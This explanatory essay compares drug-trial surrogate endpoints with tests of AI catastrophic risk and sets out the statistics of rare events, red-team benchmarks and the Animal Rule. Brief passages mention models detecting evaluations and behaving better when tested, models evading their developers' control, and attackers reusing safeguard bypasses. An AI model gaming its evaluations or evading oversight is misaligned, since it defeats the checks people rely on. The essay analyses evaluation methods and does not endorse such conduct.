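# The missing hard clinical endpoint for catastrophic AI risk

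## How does drug approval check a surrogate against what happens to patients?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence system will contribute to an event that kills or injures large numbers of people or does damage on a similar scale. The companies that build the most capable systems try to judge this risk before release, relying heavily on tests such as question sets on virology, practice networks for a model to break into, and conversations meant to tempt it into misbehaving. A test score matters only if it predicts what happens after the system is released, and for catastrophe nobody has been able to compare the prediction with the result.

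Medicine has had a milder form of this problem for decades. A drug company can learn within weeks whether a pill lowers cholesterol, but it needs years to learn whether the pill keeps people alive. Regulators sometimes accept the quick measurement, and they have ways of checking it against the slow one. Those checks have revealed both a great success and a disaster.

### Endpoints

An endpoint is the variable that investigators choose in advance to answer a trial's question. Doctors informally call an endpoint "hard" when the outcome matters in itself and is difficult to misjudge, with death the clearest case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keep a joint glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). Its closest terms are "clinical outcome", which covers how a person "feels,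 functions or survives", and "irreversible morbidity or mortality".

A surrogate endpoint substitutes for an outcome of that kind. The glossary defines it as a measure that investigators expect, on epidemiological, therapeutic or other scientific evidence, to predict the benefit patients care about without measuring that benefit directly. The FDA sorts surrogates by the strength of this evidence. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and clinical data that strongly support the prediction, and a company can win ordinary approval on it without showing the benefit directly. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for drug companies, uses blood pressure as its example, because many different drugs have lowered it and strokes and heart disease have repeatedly fallen as a result. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but lacks the clinical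 data, and a surrogate with weaker support is classed as a candidate.

An intermediate clinical endpoint falls between the surrogate and the hard endpoint. It is a real effect on the patient that doctors can observe before death or irreversible harm. The glossary's examples include exercise tolerance in people with heart failure and delayed delivery for women in preterm labour. In the second example, how the child does later matters more than the delay itself, and the FDA required the company to study that too.

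### Two trials that counted deaths

People who survive a heart attack often have extra, badly timed heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. It was reasonable to guess that a drug that suppressed these beats would prevent some of the deaths. The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that guess. They recruited 2,309 patients, tried them on one of three drugs, and kept only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients, all of whom had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate, to the active drug or a placebo.

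The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 56 deaths among the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide and 22 among the 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators could not explain the mechanism behind the extra deaths.

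At the time, cholesterol did not look like a clearly better surrogate. Earlier trials of lowering it had reduced heart attacks, but none had convincingly lengthened life, and some reviewers suspected that extra deaths from cancer and violence cancelled the gain. *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease*, the main paper of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, reported results for one drug in 1994. Doctors at 94 centres randomly assigned patients to simvastatin or placebo and followed them for a median of 5.4 years. LDL cholesterol, the kind that doctors most want to reduce, fell by 35 percent on simvastatin and rose by 1 percent on placebo. In the simvastatin group, 182 of 2,221 patients died, compared with 256 of 2,223 in the placebo group, a relative risk of 0.70 (0.58 to 0.85). Deaths from causes outside the heart and blood vessels did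 not cancel this gain, with 46 on simvastatin and 49 on placebo.

Getting this answer took more than seven years, from the study's conception in April 1987 to its end in August 1994. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent cut in mortality, the investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients and wait until 440 of them had died. Even by the end, only 52 of the 827 women had died, 27 on simvastatin and 25 on placebo, which is far too few to determine the drug's effect on women's survival separately.

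### What it takes to validate a surrogate

Extra heartbeats and cholesterol both correlated with bad outcomes, which helped doctors identify patients at risk. But doctors could not infer from the correlation what would happen when a drug changed either marker. The FDA gives the example of a drug that lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection without treating the infection. A marker may track an outcome only because both have a common cause, or a drug may change the marker and also affect the patient in some other way.

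*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) made the first formal attempt to say what more is needed. It proposed calling a variable a "surrogate" only if comparing the two arms of a trial on that variable is a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on the true endpoint.

To turn this into something checkable, let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the patient's surrogate readings up to time t, and λ(t) the hazard, meaning the rate at which patients who are still alive at time t die. In a simplified version of the notation in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, the two central conditions are:

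λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

The first condition is that the surrogate carries some information about death. The second, often called Prentice's criterion, is more demanding. It requires that once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient got tells you nothing more about their risk of death. For example, patients with the same cholesterol history must die at the same rate whether they take simvastatin or a placebo. If those on simvastatin die more often, the drug is acting by some path that the blood test misses. A further condition requires that the treatment's effect on the surrogate change the average risk of death. In CAST, the conditions cannot all have held with fewer beats meaning less danger, because suppressing the beats would then have reduced deaths, and it did not.

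The second condition is hard to verify because it asserts an equality, and a small trial can easily miss a difference that exists. A surrogate may therefore pass simply because the trial was weak. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to software for such analyses, lists lack of statistical power first among the difficulties. Another difficulty is that patients in different arms who end up with the same cholesterol reading may not be alike, even though randomisation made the arms alike at the start. One patient reached that reading with a drug, the other perhaps by being leaner or having favourable genes. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes a possible result, the "surrogate paradox", in which the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better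 outcome, but the treatment still does harm.

Statisticians therefore moved from patients to trials. Suppose several trials have measured both things. For trial number i, write αᵢ for the treatment's effect on the surrogate and βᵢ for its effect on the outcome, say the logarithm of the relative risk of death. Each trial gives one point on a graph, and the analyst fits a line:

βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + error

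If the points lie close to the line, the analyst can predict a new drug's effect on deaths from its effect on the surrogate alone, with a margin of error. If they scatter, the surrogate cannot support such predictions, even if it correlates well with death among individual patients. The Scandinavian study's point lies at about −36 percentage points of LDL cholesterol and −0.36 on the log scale. Each study gives only one point, so a single success cannot validate a surrogate.

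The simvastatin paper shows how a second trial can strengthen the case for a surrogate. In an earlier trial, surgeons bypassed part of the small intestine in heart attack survivors, which lowered LDL cholesterol by 38 percent. Coronary deaths and non-fatal heart attacks together fell by 35 percent over five years. Simvastatin lowered LDL by about as much and cut the risk of a major coronary event by 34 percent. Because a drug and an operation produced such similar reductions in both LDL and coronary events, it is harder to believe that LDL plays no part in causing those events. The FDA considers this kind of evidence, where the size of the change in the surrogate tracks the size of the improvement in patients, to be typically the strongest support a surrogate can have.

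Even so, the line is established only for the kinds of treatment that produced it. Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol failed to bring the cardiovascular benefit that researchers had expected from the correlations. *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect* (Baker, 2017) sets out conditions for using a surrogate in a new trial on the basis of several earlier trials, because relying on a surrogate can mislead.

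### Approval first, confirmation afterwards

Building such a graph takes many trials, and for many diseases those trials do not exist. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to act sooner through accelerated approval, which lets it license a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit, or on an intermediate clinical endpoint. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial, which generally measures the clinical benefit itself. The FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently. In cancer, the median time from accelerated approval to verified benefit is about three years, according to another draft guidance, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). During that time, patients risk taking a toxic drug that does not help them.

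Sometimes the check is never completed. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although the two main trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. Biogen abandoned the drug in early 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before finding out whether the drug slowed decline.

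The FDA writes that accelerated approval "should not be considered" if an adequate trial to verify the benefit will be infeasible. However, a confirmatory trial need not be under way at approval if it has to wait for an event such as an outbreak. A separate approval route exists for drugs whose efficacy nobody can ethically test in people.

### The corresponding chain for AI

An AI system also has a chain of four links from measurement to outcome. The measurement might be a model's high score on questions about handling dangerous viruses.

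1. The test score is the surrogate, the equivalent of the cholesterol reading.
2. Real ability comes next. Does somebody without laboratory training get further at the bench with the model than with a search engine and a textbook? Researchers call that difference uplift.
3. Then there has to be an attempt or a failure in the world: somebody tries to make the virus, or, in another version of the story, the model itself does something its operators never permitted.
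4. The last link is the catastrophe.

Uplift, attempts and failures are intermediate endpoints. They are real effects that people can observe earlier than a catastrophe. But one step may not lead to the next. A model may give the textbook answer and be no help with a contaminated culture. A capable model may never reach anyone who wants to misuse it, and most people who try may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

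Prentice's criterion looks very demanding here, because it would require two models with the same score to carry the same risk of catastrophe, whatever their developers did in training and whatever safeguards surround them. That is hard to believe, since one developer may have trained its model on material close to the test questions, and another model may detect that it is being tested and behave better. A catastrophe could also come by a route that no test covers, much as encainide and flecainide killed patients in a way that a count of extra heartbeats could not reveal.

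Checking any of this against the hard endpoint requires a definition of that endpoint. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a statute on the largest AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or loss above one billion dollars. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

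The statute defines a risk, but its definition is easy to adapt to an event. A catastrophe is an event, or a linked series of events, that exceeds either figure and to which an AI system materially contributed. This is slightly broader than the statute's single incident, since a linked series can include a campaign of attacks or an epidemic that spreads over months. Both figures are well below the harm people usually have in mind when they worry about AI, so cases should be easier to find.

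This endpoint is also less hard than death in a drug trial. A death certificate can settle whether a patient died, but deciding whether a model "materially" contributed to an attack requires judging what the attackers would have managed without it. The statute reinforces this comparison by excluding information that is available elsewhere in substantially similar form. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so lawful US military use would not count, regardless of the toll.

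Even with the low bar, as of October 2026 no publicly documented event had clearly passed either figure with a frontier model as a material contributor. Set beside the two drug trials, the record looks like this:

| Intervention | Effect on the surrogate | Hard endpoint, with the intervention | Hard endpoint, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin | LDL cholesterol down 35% | 182 deaths among 2,221 | 256 deaths among 2,223 |
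| Encainide or flecainide | Extra heartbeats suppressed before randomisation | 56 deaths among 730 | 22 deaths among 725 |
| A frontier AI model, or a safeguard added to one | Test scores, often dozens per model | No catastrophe to count | No comparison group |

The empty cells are different from zeros. Zero deaths on simvastatin against 256 on placebo would have been overwhelming evidence for the drug, because the placebo group would have shown how many deaths to expect. Nobody knows how many catastrophes to expect from AI systems with a given score, and a few years without one are consistent with quite different expected numbers. Developers can produce a value of α for every new model and safeguard, but there is no usable β to pair with any of these values on the fitted line.

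Under the FDA's rule, a drug would not qualify for accelerated approval if no feasible trial could confirm its benefit afterwards. AI developers have no such trial for catastrophic risk, but they still release models based on test scores. The release itself is the closest thing they have to a confirmatory trial.

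## Why can no study count AI catastrophes the way a trial counts deaths?

If the release is the trial, we get the result by waiting and counting catastrophes. The simvastatin investigators planned to wait for 440 deaths. Nobody wants to wait for even one AI catastrophe, so the practical question is how much an observer can learn from each year without one.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same every year, call it p, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p so large that the clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The largest p that survives this test satisfies

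(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 divided by n on the chance of an event after n trials without one.

For ten years without a catastrophe, the rule gives a bound of 30 percent. The rule is accurate only when p is small, and solving the equation exactly gives 26 percent. Chatbots built on large language models have been in wide use for just under four years, and four years without a catastrophe give a bound of 53 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 299 years without a catastrophe.

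The 26 percent figure is an upper bound on the yearly risk, not a best guess. Someone who puts that risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at 20 percent can both see ten years without a catastrophe and not have to change their minds much.

Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show whether the yearly risk is 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The chance of ten such years is 99.0 percent at the lower risk and 90.4 percent at the higher, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Someone who began with even odds between the two figures should end at roughly 52 to 48 in favour of the lower one. It would take about 255 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by a factor of ten.

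### Test prompts instead of years

There are few years to observe, but a developer can send a model thousands of test prompts in an afternoon. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to these prompts, where n is the number of prompts and p is the rate at which the model gives a harmful reply. AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial prompts, has 520. If a model gives no harmful replies to them, the upper bound on p is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174.

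How reassuring this is depends on how common the harm would be in a bad model:

| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result on 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

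The top row is good news for safety benchmarks, which Kaur's paper defends against critics who have concluded that they are close to worthless. A model that misbehaves once in a hundred prompts will almost never get through AdvBench unnoticed. At that rate, when the alternative is a model that misbehaves half as often, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply. Below about 1.3 harmful replies per thousand, the harmful reply is the stronger evidence. At one in 10,000, it carries some 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, because nearly every model with a rate that low would get one.

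The mathematics is elementary, and Kaur does not claim it is new. It goes back to a bound that Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983. The harm rates in the table are assumptions. Nobody has measured the true rate for help with biological weapons, for example. The paper claims only that if such a category falls in the bottom rows, a clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size cannot certify the model.

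The table also overstates what the benchmarks can show, because it treats every prompt as an independent draw. Benchmark writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between replies within a family, the set carries about 29 percent of the information that the same number of independent prompts would. A clean result on one kind of prompt also puts no limit on the harm rate for another kind, unless there is reason to think the two rates are similar. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users, and there seems to be no large public collection of real attackers' prompts.

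A developer can learn more from fewer trials by making each trial harder to pass. Suppose that a skilled team would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. One failed campaign by that team would provide about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative. To get real ones, a developer would have to test the team on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

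*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers another partial solution to the problem of zero counts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may still draw a harmful reply on the thousandth. The researchers, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, therefore estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply, which is above zero even when every sampled reply was harmless. They turned each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended it to estimate the probability of a harmful reply from the worst prompt in a much larger set.

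The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. In a broader set of tests on the single worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. This is real progress on the problem of rarity, and some of the paper's forecasts extend across three orders of magnitude. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, and the simulated attackers in these tests did not adapt to refusals. It also forecasts what a model will write, and several more steps would have to follow before anybody was poisoned. In most of the chemical tests, the researchers tracked the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, such as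 "bleach" in an answer about chlorine gas.

### The model changes before the outcome arrives

All the arithmetic on clean years assumes that p is the same every year. That is hard to defend for AI, because each year models become more capable, more people use them, and developers change the safeguards. If p can change, a clean record limits only the total risk over the whole period and doesn't show how much of that risk falls in the latest year.

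The guess matters a great deal. If the underlying rate of catastrophe doubled every year, ten years without a catastrophe would allow, at the same 95 percent standard, a risk of up to 78 percent in the tenth year and 95 percent in the eleventh. If the rate halved every year, the upper bound for the tenth year would be 0.3 percent. The record is identical in both cases, so nobody can use it to tell which trend is right.

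Delay makes this worse. Simvastatin was still the drug doctors wanted to know about when the Scandinavian study had its answer, but a frontier model usually has a successor within a year. If somebody asks a model for help with a weapon and needs three years to build and use it, the last three years of a ten-year record are incomplete. Only the first seven years count, and the bound rises from 26 to 35 percent. The models from those seven years are also older than the ones now being considered for release.

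Confidence in an old AI model should not carry over to a new one. Engineers who assess software for aircraft and power stations have faced a smaller version of this problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a programmer who repairs a fault after a failure. The repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A new AI model is a far bigger change than a repair, so there is at least as much reason to count its failure-free running time from zero.

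### One world, and perhaps one attempt

The CAST investigators could blame the drugs for the extra deaths because similar patients took a placebo, and one patient's pill had no effect on another patient's heart. AI catastrophes have no such comparison group, because there is only one world and the models are already in it. A developer could in principle withhold a model from a randomly chosen half of the world's countries, but those countries would still be harmed if an engineered virus or a computer worm crossed their borders.

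Even a supply of separate worlds would not make the trial practical. Kaur calculates that an 80 percent chance of telling a model with a 1 percent harm rate from one with half that rate requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. The same formula applies if each observation is a year in one world instead of a prompt, so a study of a safeguard that cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would need about 3,700 such years with the safeguard and as many without it.

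Even if a catastrophe did happen, the lack of a comparison group would make it hard to tell whether it would have happened without AI. The first version of Anthropic's policy on dangerous models, which Kasirzadeh (2024) examined in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, defined a catastrophic event as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model that "wouldn't have occurred without it". In a trial, researchers use the placebo group to estimate what would have happened without the treatment, at least on average.

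Kasirzadeh adds cases that the definition of an AI catastrophe doesn't settle. Attackers might combine several models that had each passed their own tests, so that no single model caused the event. Or the cause might be indirect, as when competition over AI destabilises relations between states and a war follows. Analysts who disagree about such cases will get different counts from the same history. The count also depends on the size threshold. Anthropic's policy gave thousands of deaths as its example, far above the figure in California's statute.

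The case for LDL cholesterol rested on more than one trial, whereas one AI catastrophe would supply a single, imprecise data point. If a catastrophe had occurred in exactly one of ten years, the usual 95 percent interval for the yearly risk would run from 0.25 percent to 45 percent. Governments and developers would presumably respond by changing the rules and withdrawing models, so later years would not repeat the same experiment. Catastrophes near the legal threshold could still recur, as air crashes do, and investigators could slowly build up a series of them, but not of catastrophes that destroy the institutions that would study them.

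### Does survival bias the record?

There is a stranger objection to reading anything into a clean record, which is that if the worst had happened, nobody would be around to read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked this out, mainly for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance of a giant eruption in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives one. Anyone looking back must be in a history where people survived. Among those histories, the share containing an eruption is

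PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to one in eleven, or 9 percent. The true chance is 50 percent, which is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and the paper concludes that for events certain to extinguish humanity "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that the 5.5 figure applies only if survivors already know P. If they knew P was one half, they should indeed expect to find eruptions in only one past period out of eleven. But they don't know P and have to estimate it from the number of eruptions they have found. Given that life survived, the observed frequency probably understates P, but long survival is also evidence that P is low, and the two effects cancel.

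Thomas shows the cancellation with a coin and a dog. Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its bias. His dog has a known chance of barking at each head, but it never barks. If there were h heads and the dog stays quiet at each with probability q, the chance of complete silence is qʰ, whatever the coin's bias. So once Jacob has counted the heads, the silence should not change his estimate. Heads correspond to eruptions, and barks to fatal eruptions.

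A critic will say that Jacob would still have been there if the dog had barked, whereas nobody on Earth would be here if life had ended. Thomas therefore imagines an observer on Mars who would have survived the end of life on Earth and could have recorded it. She and her contemporary on Earth know the same facts about Earth's history, except that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change anyone's estimate of volcanic risk. Philosophers disagree about how a person's own existence counts as evidence, and Thomas expects one of his premises to be controversial, but his argument seems stronger. The 5.5 comes from fixing P and predicting the record, while risk analysts have to estimate P from the record.

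The dispute makes little difference for AI. Nearly everyone survives an event with 60 deaths, so Q and the correction factor are both practically 1. The dispute does matter for human extinction. But even if Thomas is right and people may take a clean record at face value, ten clean years still give a bound of 26 percent. He shows that the observed frequency ends up close to the true chance only when the number of past periods is large.

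### Do many small deployments supply the missing sample?

One could reasonably object that the year is the wrong unit. Jones and colleagues point out that people send deployed language models billions of queries a day. On this view, each query is a small trial, so ten years without a catastrophe would amount to trillions of trials.

Counting queries instead of years does not tighten the bound on next year's risk. Let r be the chance that a single query leads to a catastrophe and N the number of queries in a year. Ten years without a catastrophe bound r at about 3/(10N), which is tiny. But next year will bring another N queries, and the chance that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. With the exact bound on r, that chance is at most 26 percent, the same bound that counting years gives. If next year brings ten times as many queries as the average year so far, the bound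 rises to 95 percent.

Aviation engineers also face this trade-off, because a large number of copies gives them more data but forces them to require a lower failure rate. Their traditional requirement for the most critical systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that, for a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes flying for 30 years, this still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

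In another 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take. A flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing a single copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure, or 114 years if they test 10,000 copies at once. A decent estimate would take longer, because it requires more than one failure. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. If the rate changes, the testers need a separate estimate for each point in time.

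A Bayesian calculation by Littlewood and Strigini gives the clearest sense of what a trial period is worth. They start from an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate. After a time t₀ without failures, that observer's probability of getting through a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The odds of lasting as long again are therefore even. A cautious AI developer might give a model to 1 percent of its users for a month, see no disaster, and then give it to everyone. The next month would contain a hundred times as much use as the pilot, and the formula gives a 1 in 101 chance of getting through it without a disaster. No sensible person would accept that figure, because sensible people already believe that catastrophe is unlikely. But then most of their confidence comes from that prior belief and very little from the pilot. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about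 software. Someone who tests a program for a thousand hours and concludes that it will typically run for a million without failing must have more or less believed that before the test.

Safe earlier models might justify such a belief. If n earlier products from the same process were all safe, and the observer again had no prior opinion, the probability that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe releases give 11/12. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. It also assumes that the earlier releases are known to have been safe, which a few years without a catastrophe cannot establish.

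Mass deployment can still provide useful evidence. The same paper mentions the Bell system's American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Engineers knew this because they had observed many switches in service. The paper adds that this preceded the large outage of 15 January 1990. Counting copies works when failures are frequent enough to appear in the count, somebody notices them, and the copies fail independently. Bad medical advice from a chatbot may meet those conditions. But copies of one AI model share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a way past the safeguards on one copy can use it on the others. A billion requests for recipes and cover letters also provide little information about what the model would do for a well-funded group with a laboratory. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to transfer a reliability estimate from one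 environment to another.

Computing has become far cheaper since then, and test runs that were once impractical are now routine. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought this had shifted the main doubt from the length of the test to whether the simulated environment and the automatic judging of results could be trusted. They still considered their basic message valid, but objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much engineers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. For AI, mass deployment can provide evidence mostly about smaller failures that happen often enough to count, including precursors of larger ones.

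## What do drug regulators do when the outcome cannot be tested in people?

Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, and no ethics board would let a company infect volunteers with it. Governments still want to stockpile a drug in case somebody releases the virus. If regulators insisted on a trial in patients, they could not approve one until an epidemic had begun.

The FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) created a regulation, usually called the Animal Rule, that lets a company show that a product works by testing it on animals. The rule covers only treatments for serious conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents. Exposing volunteers to the agent must be unethical, and it must not have been feasible to study the product after an accident or attack. A company can't use the rule if another route, such as accelerated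 approval, is open to it. It must still test the product's safety in people, which is usually possible because a healthy volunteer can take a smallpox drug without having smallpox.

### The four conditions

The FDA accepts animal evidence of effectiveness only when all of these hold:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent does its damage and how the product prevents it.
2. The product works in more than one species expected to respond as people would, or in a single species that researchers have characterised well enough to predict the human response.
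3. The endpoint in the animals is clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, generally survival or the prevention of major illness.
4. Data on how animals and people absorb and respond to the product are good enough to choose an effective human dose.

The mechanism condition is stricter than ordinary drug approval, where a company with good human trials need not explain why its drug works. Quinine and Jenner's smallpox vaccine were both in use before germ theory was accepted. One commenter asked the FDA to drop the condition, objecting that it is hard to say when scientists understand something reasonably well. The agency kept it because understanding the mechanism gives some assurance that a result in animals will carry over to people, but it did not specify how deep that understanding must be.

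Another commenter argued that several independent studies in one species should be enough. The FDA replied that repeated studies address whether a finding is credible, but the issue was whether it is relevant to humans. Ten trials in macaques, for example, will reduce uncertainty about the effect in macaques but not about whether it carries over to people. The agency wrote that there are "countless examples" of treatments that helped animals and then failed in humans.

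Accelerated approval relies on trials in patients that measure a quicker marker in place of the final outcome. Under the Animal Rule, researchers measure the hard endpoint, usually death, in animals instead of people. They can also study events that are rare, because they cause the events themselves. They can give every animal a dose that would kill most of them without treatment, then count the deaths.

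### What the company still owes

If possible, patients must receive a label before they take the product, explaining that its approval was based on efficacy studies in animals alone. A commenter had objected that the words "FDA approved" would mislead people who assumed there had been human trials, and the agency agreed that the words would be misleading without this explanation.

The company must also study the product in people once that becomes feasible and ethical, which in practice means waiting for an emergency, and must submit a plan for the study with its application. The FDA can withdraw approval if the study fails to confirm the benefit. But it concedes that a study may not be feasible in the middle of a disaster, and it does not want to send investigators into areas of exposure, so the required study may never take place. This is closer to the situation of AI developers than accelerated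 approval is, because accelerated approval assumes that the confirmatory trial can be run.

The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists 17 products approved this way, counting different forms of the same drug once. They treat or prevent the effects of nerve agents, cyanide, botulism, anthrax, plague, smallpox and radiation. The emergency that most of these products were approved for has not happened, though something close to it has for one of the smallpox drugs.

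### Tecovirimat

Tecovirimat blocks a protein that poxviruses need to form their outer envelope and spread through the body. Smallpox virus is difficult to use in animal experiments, so the main evidence came from macaques infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus. The approval therefore depended on using animals in place of people and related viruses in place of smallpox virus.

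In the macaques, the lowest dose that kept more than 90 percent alive was 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for 14 days, while rabbits needed 40 milligrams per kilogram. To find a human dose, researchers measured drug levels in the blood of healthy volunteers and compared them with the levels that had protected the animals.

Russo, Grosenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat*, describe one of the macaque experiments. They exposed 62 animals to a lethal aerosol of monkeypox virus, then started treatment between one and eight days later or gave a placebo. Of the 54 animals assigned to the drug, 49 survived, compared with 2 of the 8 on placebo. The simvastatin study needed 4,444 patients to show an effect on deaths, whereas 62 macaques were enough here because most of the untreated animals died. Survival tended to fall with longer delays,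 but not steadily. All the animals that started treatment within five days or on day seven survived, but only four of six survived in the day-six group and three of six in the day-eight group. Two animals in the day-eight group were so ill that the researchers had to put them down before the first dose.

On 13 July 2018, the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox based on animal evidence. European regulators authorised it for both smallpox and mpox, the human disease caused by monkeypox virus, also based on animal evidence. Mpox then spread around the world in 2022, which allowed researchers to test the drug in infected people in randomised trials.

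| Study | Subjects | Outcome | Tecovirimat | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and colleagues | 62 macaques, lethal dose of monkeypox virus | Survived | 49 of 54 | 2 of 8 |
| PALM007 | 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, clade I mpox | Median time until lesions resolved | 7 days | 8 days |
| STOMP | 336 patients in seven countries, clade II mpox | Clinical resolution by day 29 | 83% | 84% |

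Clade I of the virus causes more severe disease than clade II. In PALM007, patients on tecovirimat recovered at 1.13 times the rate of those on placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.31, which includes no effect. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) for STOMP and no meaningful difference in pain or clearance of the virus. Two further trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also did not show a benefit, according to the review *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*. Joseph Eron, a STOMP investigator, said that scientists had widely expected the drug to work. He was quoted in *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

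### What mpox can and cannot show about smallpox

In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox. It kept the smallpox authorisation, reasoning that the two diseases progress differently, doctors would use the drug in different circumstances, and there were still no human data on smallpox to weigh against the animal results.

That can look like special pleading. The case for the drug extrapolated from macaques with monkeypox virus to people with smallpox virus, a change in both species and virus. The mpox trials involved a smaller extrapolation, to people with the same virus (though not always the same strain), and the benefit seen in macaques disappeared. That failure should make us less confident that the drug would work against smallpox in people.

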